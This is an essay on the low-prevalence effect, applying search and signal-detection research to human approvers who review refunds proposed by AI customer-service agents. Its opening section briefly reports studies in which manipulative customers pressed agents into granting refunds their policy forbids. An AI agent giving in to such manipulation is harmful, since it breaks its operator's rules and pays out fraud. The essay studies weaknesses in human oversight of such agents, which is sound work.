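# The low-prevalence effect and missed bad requests in approval queues

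## Approving requests as a search for rare bad ones

The low-prevalence effect, a finding from the psychology of search, is that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare than when it is common. Much of the interest in it comes from airport baggage checks and cancer screening. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that well under 1% of cases in these settings contain what the screener is looking for. Approving requests from AI agents may be a similar search for something rare. Companies have begun to let these agents handle customer service, and a person may have to approve some of the actions an agent proposes, such as refunds.

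An approval queue is a stream of requests that a person approves or refuses one by one. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that a shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day and 20 of them are bad requests, meaning requests that the person should refuse because they are fraudulent or abusive, or because the customer manipulated the agent into proposing them. An approver who approves everything decides 980 cases correctly, which is 98% accuracy, but catches no bad requests. A colleague who catches 17 of the 20 but wrongly refuses 50 honest customers has an accuracy of only 94.7%, so a manager who compared the two by accuracy would wrongly favor the first.

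A customer making a bad request may falsely claim that a parcel never arrived, or send a faked photograph of damage. Xiao (肖, 2026), in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, reported for the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily that a man used AI to make pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit, claimed refunds on more than 100 orders and resold the fruit, which was in good condition. A court in Hunan convicted him of fraud. Other customers try to manipulate the agent. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested manipulative messages on five widely used models acting as customer-service agents. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, had simulated retail customers press an agent over many turns for things its policy forbids, including a refund to a new gift card at an outside email address. Agents gave in to the customers in both studies. The law firm Hogan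 Lovells describes the fraudster's task in an automated system as finding the fastest channel and telling the right story. By the time such a refund reaches the approver, the agent has already accepted the story, and the proposal may look like any other.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists call the thing a person is looking for the target. Here the targets are bad requests. Prevalence is the share of items that are targets, which is 2% in the imagined shop. Each decision has one of four outcomes.

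| | Approver refuses or holds the request | Approver approves the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad request** | Hit | Miss |
| **Good request** | False alarm | Correct pass |

The last cell is usually called a "correct reject", as it is in Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*. "Correct pass" is less confusing in a queue where people literally reject requests.

The hit rate is the share of bad requests that the approver stops, and the miss rate is the share that the approver lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of good requests that the approver stops. Each rate is calculated within one row of the table, so it does not depend on the size of the other row. An approver who misses 3 of 20 bad requests would miss 75 of 500 if nothing about the approver changed. When the miss rate changes with prevalence, the cause is therefore a change in how the approver works.

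### Sensitivity and criterion

An approver can miss a bad request because it looked just like a good one, or because it looked somewhat odd but they approved it anyway. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from engineering in the 1950s, separates these two causes mathematically.

The theory assumes that every request gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is bad. One clothes seller in Xiao's report became suspicious of a photograph of a cut-up garment because the cut edge was an even sawtooth and a bow had disappeared. Most cases are less clear. Honest customers sometimes send strange photographs, and some frauds look entirely ordinary. On a graph with suspicion on the horizontal axis and the frequency of each level on the vertical axis, good requests form a bell curve towards the left, and bad requests form a second, overlapping bell curve further right.

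Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks, in units of the curves' standard deviation. At a d′ of 0 the reviewer cannot tell good from bad at all. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer starts to object. Its zero point is where the curves cross; a positive c means that the reviewer demands more evidence and objects less. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give equations for working out d′ and c from a person's hits and false alarms. Solving them the other way round gives:

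hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x. The bad requests' curve peaks at d′/2 and the good requests' curve at −d′/2. Each rate in the formulas is the area under one of these curves to the right of c.

Stanislaw and Todorov use an example with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a criterion (c) of −0.5, which describes a reviewer who is quick to object. The hit rate is 93% and the false-alarm rate is 31%. If the reviewer's criterion moves to +0.5, the hit rate drops to 69% and the false-alarm rate to 7%. The reviewer still distinguishes fraud from honesty equally well, but misses more than four times as many bad requests.

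All this assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal width as the more doubtful assumption, and one cannot test it with simple yes-or-no decisions. It is doubtful for refunds too, since bad requests probably range from clumsy lies to near-perfect ones and so vary more than good requests do. The formulas are good for reasoning about the direction and rough size of effects.

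They also help to explain why rarity should move a criterion in the first place. Landy derives the best criterion for a reviewer who knows the prevalence. If both kinds of error matter equally, and c runs from the crossing point as above, it is

c = ln(number of good items ÷ number of bad items) ÷ d′

With equal numbers of good and bad requests, the logarithm is zero and the criterion belongs where the curves cross. With 980 good requests, 20 bad ones and a d′ of 2, the criterion rises to about 1.95 and the hit rate falls to 17%. A reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible should therefore let about five out of six bad requests through. The answer changes if one kind of error is worse than the other. To bring the criterion back to the crossing point in this queue, stopping a bad request instead of paying it would have to be worth 49 times as much as paying a good one instead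 of refusing it. Landy points to the same conflict in airports and radiology, where the rarity of targets favours a high criterion and the seriousness of a miss favours a low one. People usually move their criterion less than the formula prescribes, but they tend to move it in the right direction, so a reviewer who objects less when fraud is rare is not necessarily lazy.

### Why a bad request gets approved

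People often run together several different things under the heading "rare events are hard". They have different causes and call for different remedies.

One effect of low prevalence is arithmetic. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 catches 84% of bad requests and wrongly stops 16% of good ones. If half of all requests are bad, 84% of this reviewer's objections are right. If 2% are bad, only about 10% are right, because there are so many more good requests. The reviewer misses 16% of bad requests in both queues, so this effect doesn't directly let more fraud through. It may do so indirectly, because a reviewer who finds that nine out of ten objections are to honest customers' requests has a reason to stop objecting.

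The low-prevalence effect is a change in the miss rate itself. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* gives an example with the same prevalence as the refund queue. Volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons at a prevalence of 50%, the equivalent of 20 threats in 40 bags, and about 40% when the same weapons appeared at 2%, or 20 in 1,000. (The experiment that started this line of research, in 2005, found a rise from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.)

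Caruso and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the criterion and find little change in sensitivity. In the leading model they describe, searchers also have a quitting threshold, the point at which they stop looking and pass the item. For refunds, raising the criterion would mean seeing the odd photograph and approving the refund anyway, while quitting early would mean never opening the photograph. Both are less certain with refunds than the luggage results might suggest, because an approver reads a case file and weighs a story, which is only partly a matter of scanning a picture for an object.

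The vigilance decrement, a separate effect, is the fall in detection as a watch or shift goes on. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its experimental study to Norman Mackworth's 1948 work, in which the decline was robust after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or information about performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Researchers still disagree about whether the observer's criterion rises, sensitivity falls or attention goes elsewhere, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, treat the cause as an open question after more than 75 years.

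The effects of rarity and tiredness are hard to separate because dull jobs tend to involve both. Some experimenters have separated them by mixing common and rare types of target in one session, so that the person is equally alert for both. People generally still miss more of the rare type. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* presents this as a sign that vigilance cannot fully explain the low-prevalence effect, which seems right because a tired observer should miss both types alike.

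The two can also add up. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* reports an experiment in which people watched for targets in blocks of just under two minutes, with either 16 or 2 targets per block. In the first block, they missed 29% of the frequent targets and 40% of the rare ones. Misses of frequent targets then fell to around 17%, while misses of rare targets climbed as high as 76% by the last block. With only two targets in a block, any single percentage is imprecise, but the gap became clearer as the session went on. Klein and Feltmate review an older experiment with a similar but milder pattern. People judged whether one of six disks was slightly larger than the rest, and the experimenters varied the share of trials with a larger disk from 2% to 36%. The criterion rose a little over time, more so when targets were rare, while sensitivity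 held steady.

Habitual approval is a fourth possibility. Someone who has pressed "approve" 300 times in a row may press it again before considering the request. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions a similar motor habit, answering "absent" too fast, as the source of the prevalence effect in some circumstances. In a refund queue, the habit could also develop for reasons unrelated to the rarity of fraud, such as a daily quota or an agent that has nearly always been right.

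Hit and false-alarm rates do not reliably distinguish a habit of approving requests unread from a change of criterion. Suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 starts to approve half of all requests unread. The hit rate falls from 84% to 42% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 8%. The standard equations then give a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 0.8, as if the reviewer had become both less able and more lenient, even though the reviewer still judges the requests they read as well as before. Klein and Feltmate raise the same difficulty about observers who look away during a long watch.

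A remedy can fail if it addresses the wrong cause. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items late in a shift. The usual reason is a change in criterion, and employers have adopted remedies for it that would fail if the problem were sensitivity. For refunds, a shorter shift might help against the vigilance decrement but do little for an approver who expects from the start that every request will be honest.

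Approvers' expectations depend partly on feedback about whether their decisions were right. Refund work probably supplies this feedback unevenly, because an honest customer who is refused a refund will complain, while a fraudster who gets paid will keep quiet. An employer can fill part of the gap with seeded test items, which are requests with a known answer placed in the stream to test, train or alert the reviewer. An employer can also change the stream with an automated filter, which is software that decides which items a person sees. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor whom Xiao quotes, recommends roughly this, with software making the first decision on small, ordinary claims and people reviewing frequent claimants, new accounts and large orders. If a filter sent the approver 200 of 1,000 requests, including 18 of the 20 bad ones, prevalence among the requests the approver sees would rise from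 2% to 9%, but the other two bad requests would go through without anyone looking at them.

No one seems to have run an experiment that varies the share of bad requests in a refund queue and counts the misses. We therefore have to infer from similar kinds of work which of these causes operate when a person signs off on an agent's refunds, and how strongly. Those inferences are reliable only to the extent that the work resembles refund approval.

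## The 2005 baggage experiment and why rare targets are missed

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment that imitated baggage screening. Observers looked for a target among other objects in pictures that somewhat resembled X-rayed luggage, and the researchers varied how many of the pictures contained one. Observers missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, about 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

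The observers' response times suggested that many of the misses were searches that ended too early. Someone who searches at 1% prevalence answers "absent" to nearly every picture and is nearly always right. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that these correct answers lead people to stop sooner and sooner, until they give up in less time than they need, on average, to find a target.

Researchers have since found the effect in many other kinds of search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists searches involving horizontal lines among vertical ones, letters, driving hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. These are all visual, so how far the effect carries over to refund files depends on its cause, which psychologists have argued about since 2007.

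### Pressing the wrong key

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that observers often saw the rare target, but only after they had pressed "absent" out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables, in arrays of 3 to 18 grey photographs. Each person searched 200 arrays at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. The experimenters warned them that tools would be rare and that they should resist answering "absent" automatically. Half the observers had a third key, which they could press during the next trial to reverse their last answer.

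The miss rates were as follows:

| Arrays containing a tool | No correction key | With the key, first answers | With the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Without the key, the result was close to that of 2005, although Wolfe and colleagues had told observers whether they were right and Fleck and Mitroff did not. Caruso and colleagues examine in their meta-analysis whether feedback changes the effect. With the key, observers corrected nearly two thirds of their misses in the rare condition. Misses made up 94% of all corrections. Even observers without the key slowed down by about 0.16 seconds after missing a rare tool, compared with the trials just before the miss. Nobody had told them about the mistake, so they must have noticed it themselves on some of these trials.

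Fleck and Mitroff's data support a slightly weaker claim than their conclusion that prevalence does not affect errors when people can correct them. Each group had only ten people, and each person in the rare condition was shown only 20 tools. After corrections, the miss rate still rose from 4% at the highest prevalence to 10% at the other two, a difference that could not be reliably distinguished from chance with groups this small. The experiment does establish that many misses in a fast, easy search are motor errors.

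Speed matters to this explanation. Observers took less than three seconds per array on average. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that slips explain misses in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Baggage screeners work at a pace much closer to the experiment's, spending three to five seconds on each bag.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) replied with a study using more realistic pictures, *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. Observers searched X-ray images of luggage and could correct their answers, but the low-prevalence effect remained. The two results are compatible. A hammer among birds and toys is easy to recognize, so an observer who answers too soon will often realize the mistake a moment later. But an observer may never recognize a weapon lying under other objects in an X-ray image, and so would have no reason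 to correct the answer.

Wolfe and colleagues found a similar result when they tried to slow observers down. They gave people "speeding tickets" for very fast responses, but the miss rate stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff objected that people could have avoided the penalty by waiting before they began to search, which would have delayed their responses without lengthening the search. The objection is reasonable, so the experiment does not establish how much haste contributes to misses.

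### Two thresholds

A better test of the habit explanation is to make "present" the common answer. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, ran a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. If pressing one key repeatedly makes people fast and careless with it, participants should have become fast and careless with "present". They did make more false alarms, but their "present" answers did not speed up, and their rare "absent" answers became much slower.

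In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert raised and lowered prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. Observers' criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but their sensitivity and the time they took to answer "present" did not.

Wolfe and Van Wert explain this pattern with two thresholds, which work at different points in the search:

1. The observer looks at one item and judges how much it resembles a target. If the evidence exceeds the criterion, the observer answers "present" and the search is over.
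2. If it does not, the observer moves on to another item and judges that one.
3. This continues until the search reaches the quitting threshold. The observer then answers "absent", whether or not any items remain unexamined.

When targets are rare, observers raise their criterion and quit searching sooner. The change in criterion explains why false alarms are few when targets are rare and many when they are common, and how someone can look straight at a weapon and pass it. The change in quitting threshold explains why observers miss targets they never looked at. It also explains why they answer "absent" quickly when targets are rare and slowly when nearly every bag has one, since an observer who expects a weapon keeps looking for it. The "present" times stay steady because observers give that answer when they happen to reach the target, and neither threshold affects how soon they reach it.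 A single criterion would not explain the response times, and Wolfe and Van Wert reject models of that kind.

A simple calculation shows how the two thresholds combine. Let s be the chance that the search reaches the target before it stops, and r the chance that the observer recognizes the target once they look at it. Then

hit rate = s × r

Suppose that when targets are common, an observer looks at 95% of them and reports 95% of those they look at. The observer then finds about 90% of all targets. If rarity reduces the first rate to 80% and the second to 90%, the hit rate falls to 72%. The observer now misses 28% of targets, including 20% they never looked at and 8% they looked at but passed.

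These figures are invented, but an eye tracker can measure the real proportions. Peltier and Becker recorded where people looked while they searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. According to *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), people in that study had never looked at the target in 76% of their misses. In the rest, they looked at it but failed to recognize it. Low prevalence also made people spend less time looking at each non-target and more time looking at a target, as one would expect if they began each judgement leaning towards "not a target".

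The quitting threshold depends on how long targets usually take to find, as well as how often they appear. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, the experimenters tracked people's eye movements and secretly added the target to the display partway through the search, which let them control how long people took to find it. When targets usually turned up after about two seconds, people gave up on displays without a target over three seconds sooner than in a control experiment without this manipulation, a drop of about 25%. They also looked at fewer items than when targets turned up after four seconds. People seem to learn how long a successful search normally takes and stop soon after that.

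### Searches that nobody can quit

In *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015) tested whether people miss rare targets because of a bias in perception or because of something later, such as stopping too soon or pressing the wrong key. Besides an ordinary search with eye tracking, they used rapid displays, which present items one after another at a pace set by the experimenter. Observers cannot end these trials early, but the low-prevalence effect still appeared, so at least part of it must arise while people are looking at the material.

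Becker and colleagues removed the end of the trial. In their first experiment, run online, 193 people searched for a T or an L among similar shapes. For some, 24 shapes drifted across the screen for 24 minutes without a break, and they pressed a key only when they saw a target. For others, the shapes stood still and changed every six seconds. A target appeared in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods.

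Averaged over the moving and still displays, people found 48% of the more frequent targets and 44% of the rare ones. The researchers detected no difference in the size of this drop between the two types of display. In a second experiment, each person looked for both letters at once, with one appearing in 40% of the periods and the other in 10%. They found 41% of the common letters and 37% of the rare ones. Half of all periods contained a target, so a general readiness to give up cannot explain why people did worse with the rare letter.

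Becker and colleagues suggest that the important threshold comes earlier, before people examine anything closely. People first take in the whole scene roughly, and each item draws their attention more strongly the more it stands out and the more it resembles the target. Only items above an "activation threshold" get a closer look. If rarity raises this threshold, people will pass over more items. In a still display they will also finish sooner, because they run out of items that seem worth examining, and this would look like quitting early.

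The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. The drop was under five percentage points, whereas Peltier and Becker had found that people detected a target twice as often at 50% prevalence as at 10%. Their range of prevalence was a little wider, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The still displays of 2024 also stayed on the screen for six seconds whatever people pressed, so a hasty answer saved them no time. In most search experiments, and in most jobs, a hasty answer brings up the next case, and quitting may add a good deal to the effect in those conditions. Becker and colleagues also acknowledge that, without eye tracking, they cannot rule out that people sometimes stopped watching the moving shapes. Their experiments do show that the low-prevalence effect can occur when people cannot end a trial early.

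### What eye tracking adds

In 2026 the same laboratory tested a remedy. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added test items to a search for rare letters. Each test item contained a target, and after the observer answered, a red circle showed where it was. With these items added, people found more of the real targets without making more false alarms. In the first two experiments they also took longer to answer "absent", which looked like a change in the quitting threshold.

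The second experiment gave a reason to doubt this. People searched for a T and an O at the same time, and the researchers varied which letter the test items contained. People's detection of a letter improved more when it appeared more often in the test items. When every test item contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one, although a more thorough search should have helped with both.

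The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 people searching displays of 24 items. Without test items, they found 68% of the targets, never looked at about 18%, and looked at but failed to recognize the remaining 14% or so. Not looking accounted for a little over half of the misses, well below the 76% in the earlier study, so the balance between the two kinds of miss evidently depends on the task. With test items, people found 76% of the targets, and the share they never looked at was only 12.5%. Yet they examined about the same number of items before answering "absent" (16.8 with test items and 16.5 without), and the rate of failures to recognize a target did not change reliably.

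People changed the order in which they looked. Over roughly the first twelve fixations, they favored shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the test items. Psychologists call this guidance, and it is a third possible source of misses, alongside the criterion and the quitting threshold. If two observers each examine 16 of 24 items, the one who starts with the most likely items will find more targets.

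This is good evidence about how test items help but weaker evidence about why people miss rare targets, because a remedy can work without acting on the cause of the problem. The test items also doubled the share of displays that contained a target, from 20% to 40%, and Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit to targets seeming more common.

Other attempted remedies failed. Becker and colleagues describe experiments in which an eye tracker showed people, as they searched, which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. People did not search any more thoroughly, and the effect stayed the same size. The experiments therefore leave open whether a more thorough search would have helped, but they suggest that giving people information does not easily change when they stop searching. Showing half of the items at a time did not reduce the effect, and making people wait before they could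 answer did not eliminate it.

The low-prevalence effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues changed the question, asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target in every display instead of saying whether a target was present. Gillies and Kosovicheva then added a second step, in which people said whether the item they had picked was a target, and the effect returned at that step. By then people had already searched the display and chosen their best candidate, so stopping early is an unlikely explanation. The result fits a raised criterion much better.

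### The same mechanisms in a refund request

Everything that follows about refunds is inference. In one example file, a customer says that a coat arrived torn, and the agent proposes a full refund without a return. The file contains the agent's summary, a photograph, the customer's order history and a long chat in which the agent asked for the coat back and gave up after the customer refused six times.

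An approver who stops early might read only the summary, and find a torn coat and a reasonable proposal. This is probably the closest parallel to the experiments, since the approver also decides when to stop and move to the next case. The experiment on detection times also suggests that if most of the bad requests an approver catches are obvious from the summary, the approver may come to treat the time it takes to read a summary as long enough for any file.

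The criterion would apply once the approver has read the chat. Six refusals are a little suspicious, but honest customers also get angry when a shop asks them to post a torn coat. The approver has to decide whether the refusals justify holding the refund, and will probably want more evidence after seeing only honest requests all morning. The idea of a criterion isn't specific to pictures, so this parallel is fairly strong too. The criterion may even matter more for refunds than for letters, because a dishonest claim can remain doubtful after a careful reading, while a T is easy to recognize once somebody looks at it.

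Guidance would affect which part of the file the approver opens first. Someone who has mostly caught faked photographs may go straight to the photograph, find that the tear in the coat is real and never reach the chat. The experiment with T and O suggests this, because practice with one kind of target did not help with the other. But the guidance that Becker and colleagues measured depends on taking in a whole display at a glance and being drawn to certain shapes. Nobody can take in a long chat that way, so this is the most speculative of the parallels.

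An approver can make a similar slip of the hand by clicking "approve" and noticing the problem a moment later. This is likely only if approvers handle files within a few seconds, as Fleck and Mitroff's observers did. It also matters whether the approver can still stop the payment. A short delay before the money leaves would serve the same purpose as the correction key, but it would help only with mistakes that the approver notices unprompted.

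Some companies might drop the approval click and let refunds go through unless a person watching the stream steps in. This would resemble the moving displays, where people responded only to targets. The low-prevalence effect appeared there too, so removing the "approve" button would probably not eliminate it.

An employer could find out which mechanism is at work by recording which parts of each file the approver opens and for how long. If approvers who miss a bad request usually haven't opened the part that shows the problem, they are stopping too early or looking in the wrong place. If they had that part open for some time and approved the refund anyway, the criterion is the more likely cause. This would be less precise than eye tracking, since an approver can open a chat without reading it.

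## How feedback changes the effect

A raised criterion is one of the likelier reasons an approver lets bad requests through, and how far it rises seems to depend on what people learn about their own mistakes. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to examine this. Each comparison was between searches at low prevalence (1% to 30%) and searches at medium prevalence (40% to 60%).

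They expressed each change as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by how much scores typically vary. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence value, so a negative g for the criterion means that people objected less readily when targets were rare. The average was −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. If people's criteria follow a bell curve, a typical person looking for rare targets demands more evidence than about 96% of people looking for common ones. For sensitivity, g was only 0.13, and its interval (−0.11 to 0.37) included zero.

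The direction of the shift is more certain than its size. Caruso and colleagues expect the result of a new study to fall anywhere between −3.50 and −0.10. Small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones. This can happen when small studies with unremarkable results stay unpublished, but Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are a likelier explanation. They also left out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because the publications did not report enough data. The true average may therefore be smaller than 1.80. Most of the low-prevalence conditions lay between 2% and 5%. That range covers the imagined refund queue, but a shop with one bad request in 500 would fall outside it.

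The main new finding is that g was 0.97 more negative when experimenters told people after every trial whether they were right than when they gave no feedback. The interval around this estimate is wide (−1.86 to −0.08), and this was one of only two reliable results among 24 regressions, where chance alone would produce about one. The other was that the shift grew by about 0.054 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. On that estimate, the shift between 50% and 2% prevalence is larger than the shift between 50% and 20% by about as much as feedback adds.

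Summaries at the end of a block of trials had no reliable effect (0.14), but all six estimates came from a single publication, so we can infer little from them about a weekly report to refund staff. The result for feedback after every trial would also be rather weak on its own, but it is more convincing alongside experiments that added or removed feedback while keeping the task the same.

### When rarity makes people object more

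People sometimes respond to rarity in the opposite way. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the experimenters made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students, who saw blue dots as often as before, hardly changed their answers.

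As clear examples of something become rare, people begin to count milder cases as examples too. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. It still happened when the experimenters warned students that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they paid students to keep their answers consistent.

Their last experiment closely resembles an approval queue. They asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and press "approve" or "reject" for 240 short proposals for scientific studies. A separate group had already rated the proposals. In one they found ambiguous, researchers would give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching. For some students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start.

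In signal detection terms, the students' criterion fell. If approvers' criterion also fell when fraud became rare, they would catch more of the doubtful bad requests but also refuse more honest customers with odd photographs. However, the proposals averaged only 25 words, and nobody could tell the students whether they had decided correctly, because no fact settles whether an ambiguous study is ethical. A refund claim, by contrast, is usually either true or false, even if the approver never finds out which.

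### Adding and removing feedback

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that making blue dots rarer had opposite effects in the same task, depending on whether people got feedback. Their main analysis covered 51 people, who each judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In each set, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range, and then only 10% did, without any announcement. After the change, people called fewer dots blue when they had feedback, as the low-prevalence effect predicts, and more when they didn't. Sensitivity stayed about the same.

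Lyu and colleagues explain this by what people can observe about themselves. Everyone has a rough idea of how often they say "yes", but people need feedback to know how often they are wrong. The refund reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 can illustrate the difference:

| In 1,000 requests | Half are bad | 2% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Objections | 500 | 172 |
| False alarms | 79 | 155 |
| Misses | 79 | 3 |

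Without feedback, the reviewer notices only that objections have fallen by two thirds. They may conclude that they have become careless and start to object more. With full feedback, they learn that nearly all their mistakes are false alarms and start to object less.

Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012) describe a strategy of equalizing the number of misses and false alarms in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*. At 50% prevalence, this strategy keeps the criterion (c) neutral. In the queue with 20 bad requests, the reviewer would have to raise c to about 1.25, which would produce 12 false alarms and 12 misses, so the reviewer would miss 60% of the bad requests.

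Other researchers have compared people with and without feedback in more practical tasks. Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018, *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*) asked people whether two pictures showed the same stranger. Wolfe (2022, *How one block of trials influences the next*) collected more than 300,000 decisions from 803 people about whether a picture of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*) asked experts and novices to identify abnormal blood cells. Cox (2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*) returned to the search for a T among Ls, with about 100 people in each of two experiments.

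| Task | When targets were rare, with feedback | When targets were rare, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Dots (Lyu and colleagues) | Higher criterion | Lower criterion |
| Faces (Papesh and colleagues) | Low-prevalence effect | No low-prevalence effect |
| Skin (Wolfe) | Higher criterion | No reliable change |
| Blood cells (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe) | Higher criterion | No reliable change |
| Letters (Cox) | More misses, shorter searches | More false alarms, no reliable change in misses |

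The low-prevalence effect appeared in all five tasks when people got feedback. Removing the feedback usually eliminated the effect, but clearly reversed it only for the dots. This reversal, called concept change, therefore seems less dependable than the low-prevalence effect.

The low-prevalence effect can occur without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff found it without telling participants whether their answers were right, although they did warn them that the tools they were searching for would be rare. Papesh and colleagues think that feedback works by teaching people how rare the targets are, and a warning may do the same. If so, approvers whose manager has told them that fraud is rare could have a high criterion for flagging requests before they receive any feedback.

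The effects of feedback can also last. In Wolfe's study, people who had judged 80 pictures with feedback at 20% prevalence were more reluctant to report a melanoma in their next set, while those who had received feedback at 50% prevalence were more willing. Neither effect faded noticeably during the next set of 80 or with the time between sets, which was sometimes more than a day. Sets without feedback had no clear influence on the next one. Wolfe suggests that the prevalence people see in training might shape how they work afterwards, though both sets in his study involved the same task.

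Feedback may make the low-prevalence effect worse. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, had people compare faces with identity cards and gave them feedback after every decision, only after errors, or never. Feedback increased the effect, and it affected both people's ability to tell the faces apart and their criterion. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a paper on security professionals who check identity cards, advises against feedback as a cure. It adds that complete feedback is impossible in such work, because an employer who already knew the right answers would not need a screener.

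### Telling people that they miss more than they do

If people raise their criterion because they hear mostly about false alarms, hearing more about misses should lower it. Schwark and colleagues tested this by falsely telling people, on 20% of the trials without a target, that they had missed one. People found more of the real targets but made more false alarms. They were also earning and losing points for their answers, so the false feedback may not have been the only cause.

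*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota) tested feedback without points. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. Four times during the session, the experimenters told one group that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. This group then missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback. They also made more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change reliably. A third group, told they were doing better than average, performed much like the people without feedback.

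Caruso and colleagues describe this result as a reversal of the low-prevalence effect. Kunar and colleagues claim only a reduction, which is the safer reading because nobody in their experiment searched at a high prevalence. The result suggests that summaries can matter, because four messages were enough to shift the criterion, whereas the meta-analysis found no reliable effect of feedback given after blocks.

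In a second experiment, researchers tried to avoid the extra false alarms by telling people they were making too many errors of both kinds. False alarms still rose, and this time misses did not fall reliably.

The extra false alarms would be a serious problem in a refund queue. If false feedback lowered a reviewer's c from 1.25 to 0.75, with d′ still at 2, the reviewer would catch 12 of the 20 bad requests in the queue of 1,000, up from 8. The reviewer would also refuse 39 honest customers, up from 12, which is about seven more for each extra bad request caught.

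The employer would also have to deceive its staff by telling them they had approved frauds that never existed. Lyu and colleagues note that Schwark's team recognized the ethical problem, and doubt that the method would work for long, since people stop relying on information they know is unreliable. Refund staff could easily find out by asking to see the cases they had supposedly missed. False criticism may also discourage people. The group that heard they were missing 40% of cancers rated their own effort and motivation lowest, even though they took longer to decide that a mammogram was clear.

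Honest encouragement might achieve some of the same benefit. In another of Kunar's experiments, people who first read an emotive passage about the importance of finding cancers missed fewer cancers than people who read a neutral passage, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Each group had only 20 people. A passage about refund fraud would probably also move its readers less.

### Complaints and silence in refund work

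Refund approvers usually hear at once from honest customers they refused, but late or never about frauds they approved. Fraudsters also have reason to complain when refused, so approvers may be told that a correct refusal was a mistake.

Wolfe describes a different imbalance at airports, where screeners get some feedback when they stop a bag, because a colleague opens it on the spot, but probably none when they let a weapon through. Opening the bag settles whether the screener was right, which a complaint about a refund often doesn't do.

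Nobody appears to have tested feedback that reports false alarms immediately but reports misses late or never. The experiments suggest two predictions, both inferences, and which one applies depends on whether the complaints reach the approver.

If they do, the approver's criterion should rise, possibly further than it would with complete feedback. An approver who receives complete feedback and tries to equalize the two kinds of error would stop at 12 false alarms and 12 misses. One who hears only complaints would know about the 12 false alarms but none of the misses, and so would still have a reason to refuse fewer requests. In principle, the criterion would keep rising until the approver refused none. Real approvers would presumably stop earlier, because they know that fraud exists and that their employer expects them to catch some of it.

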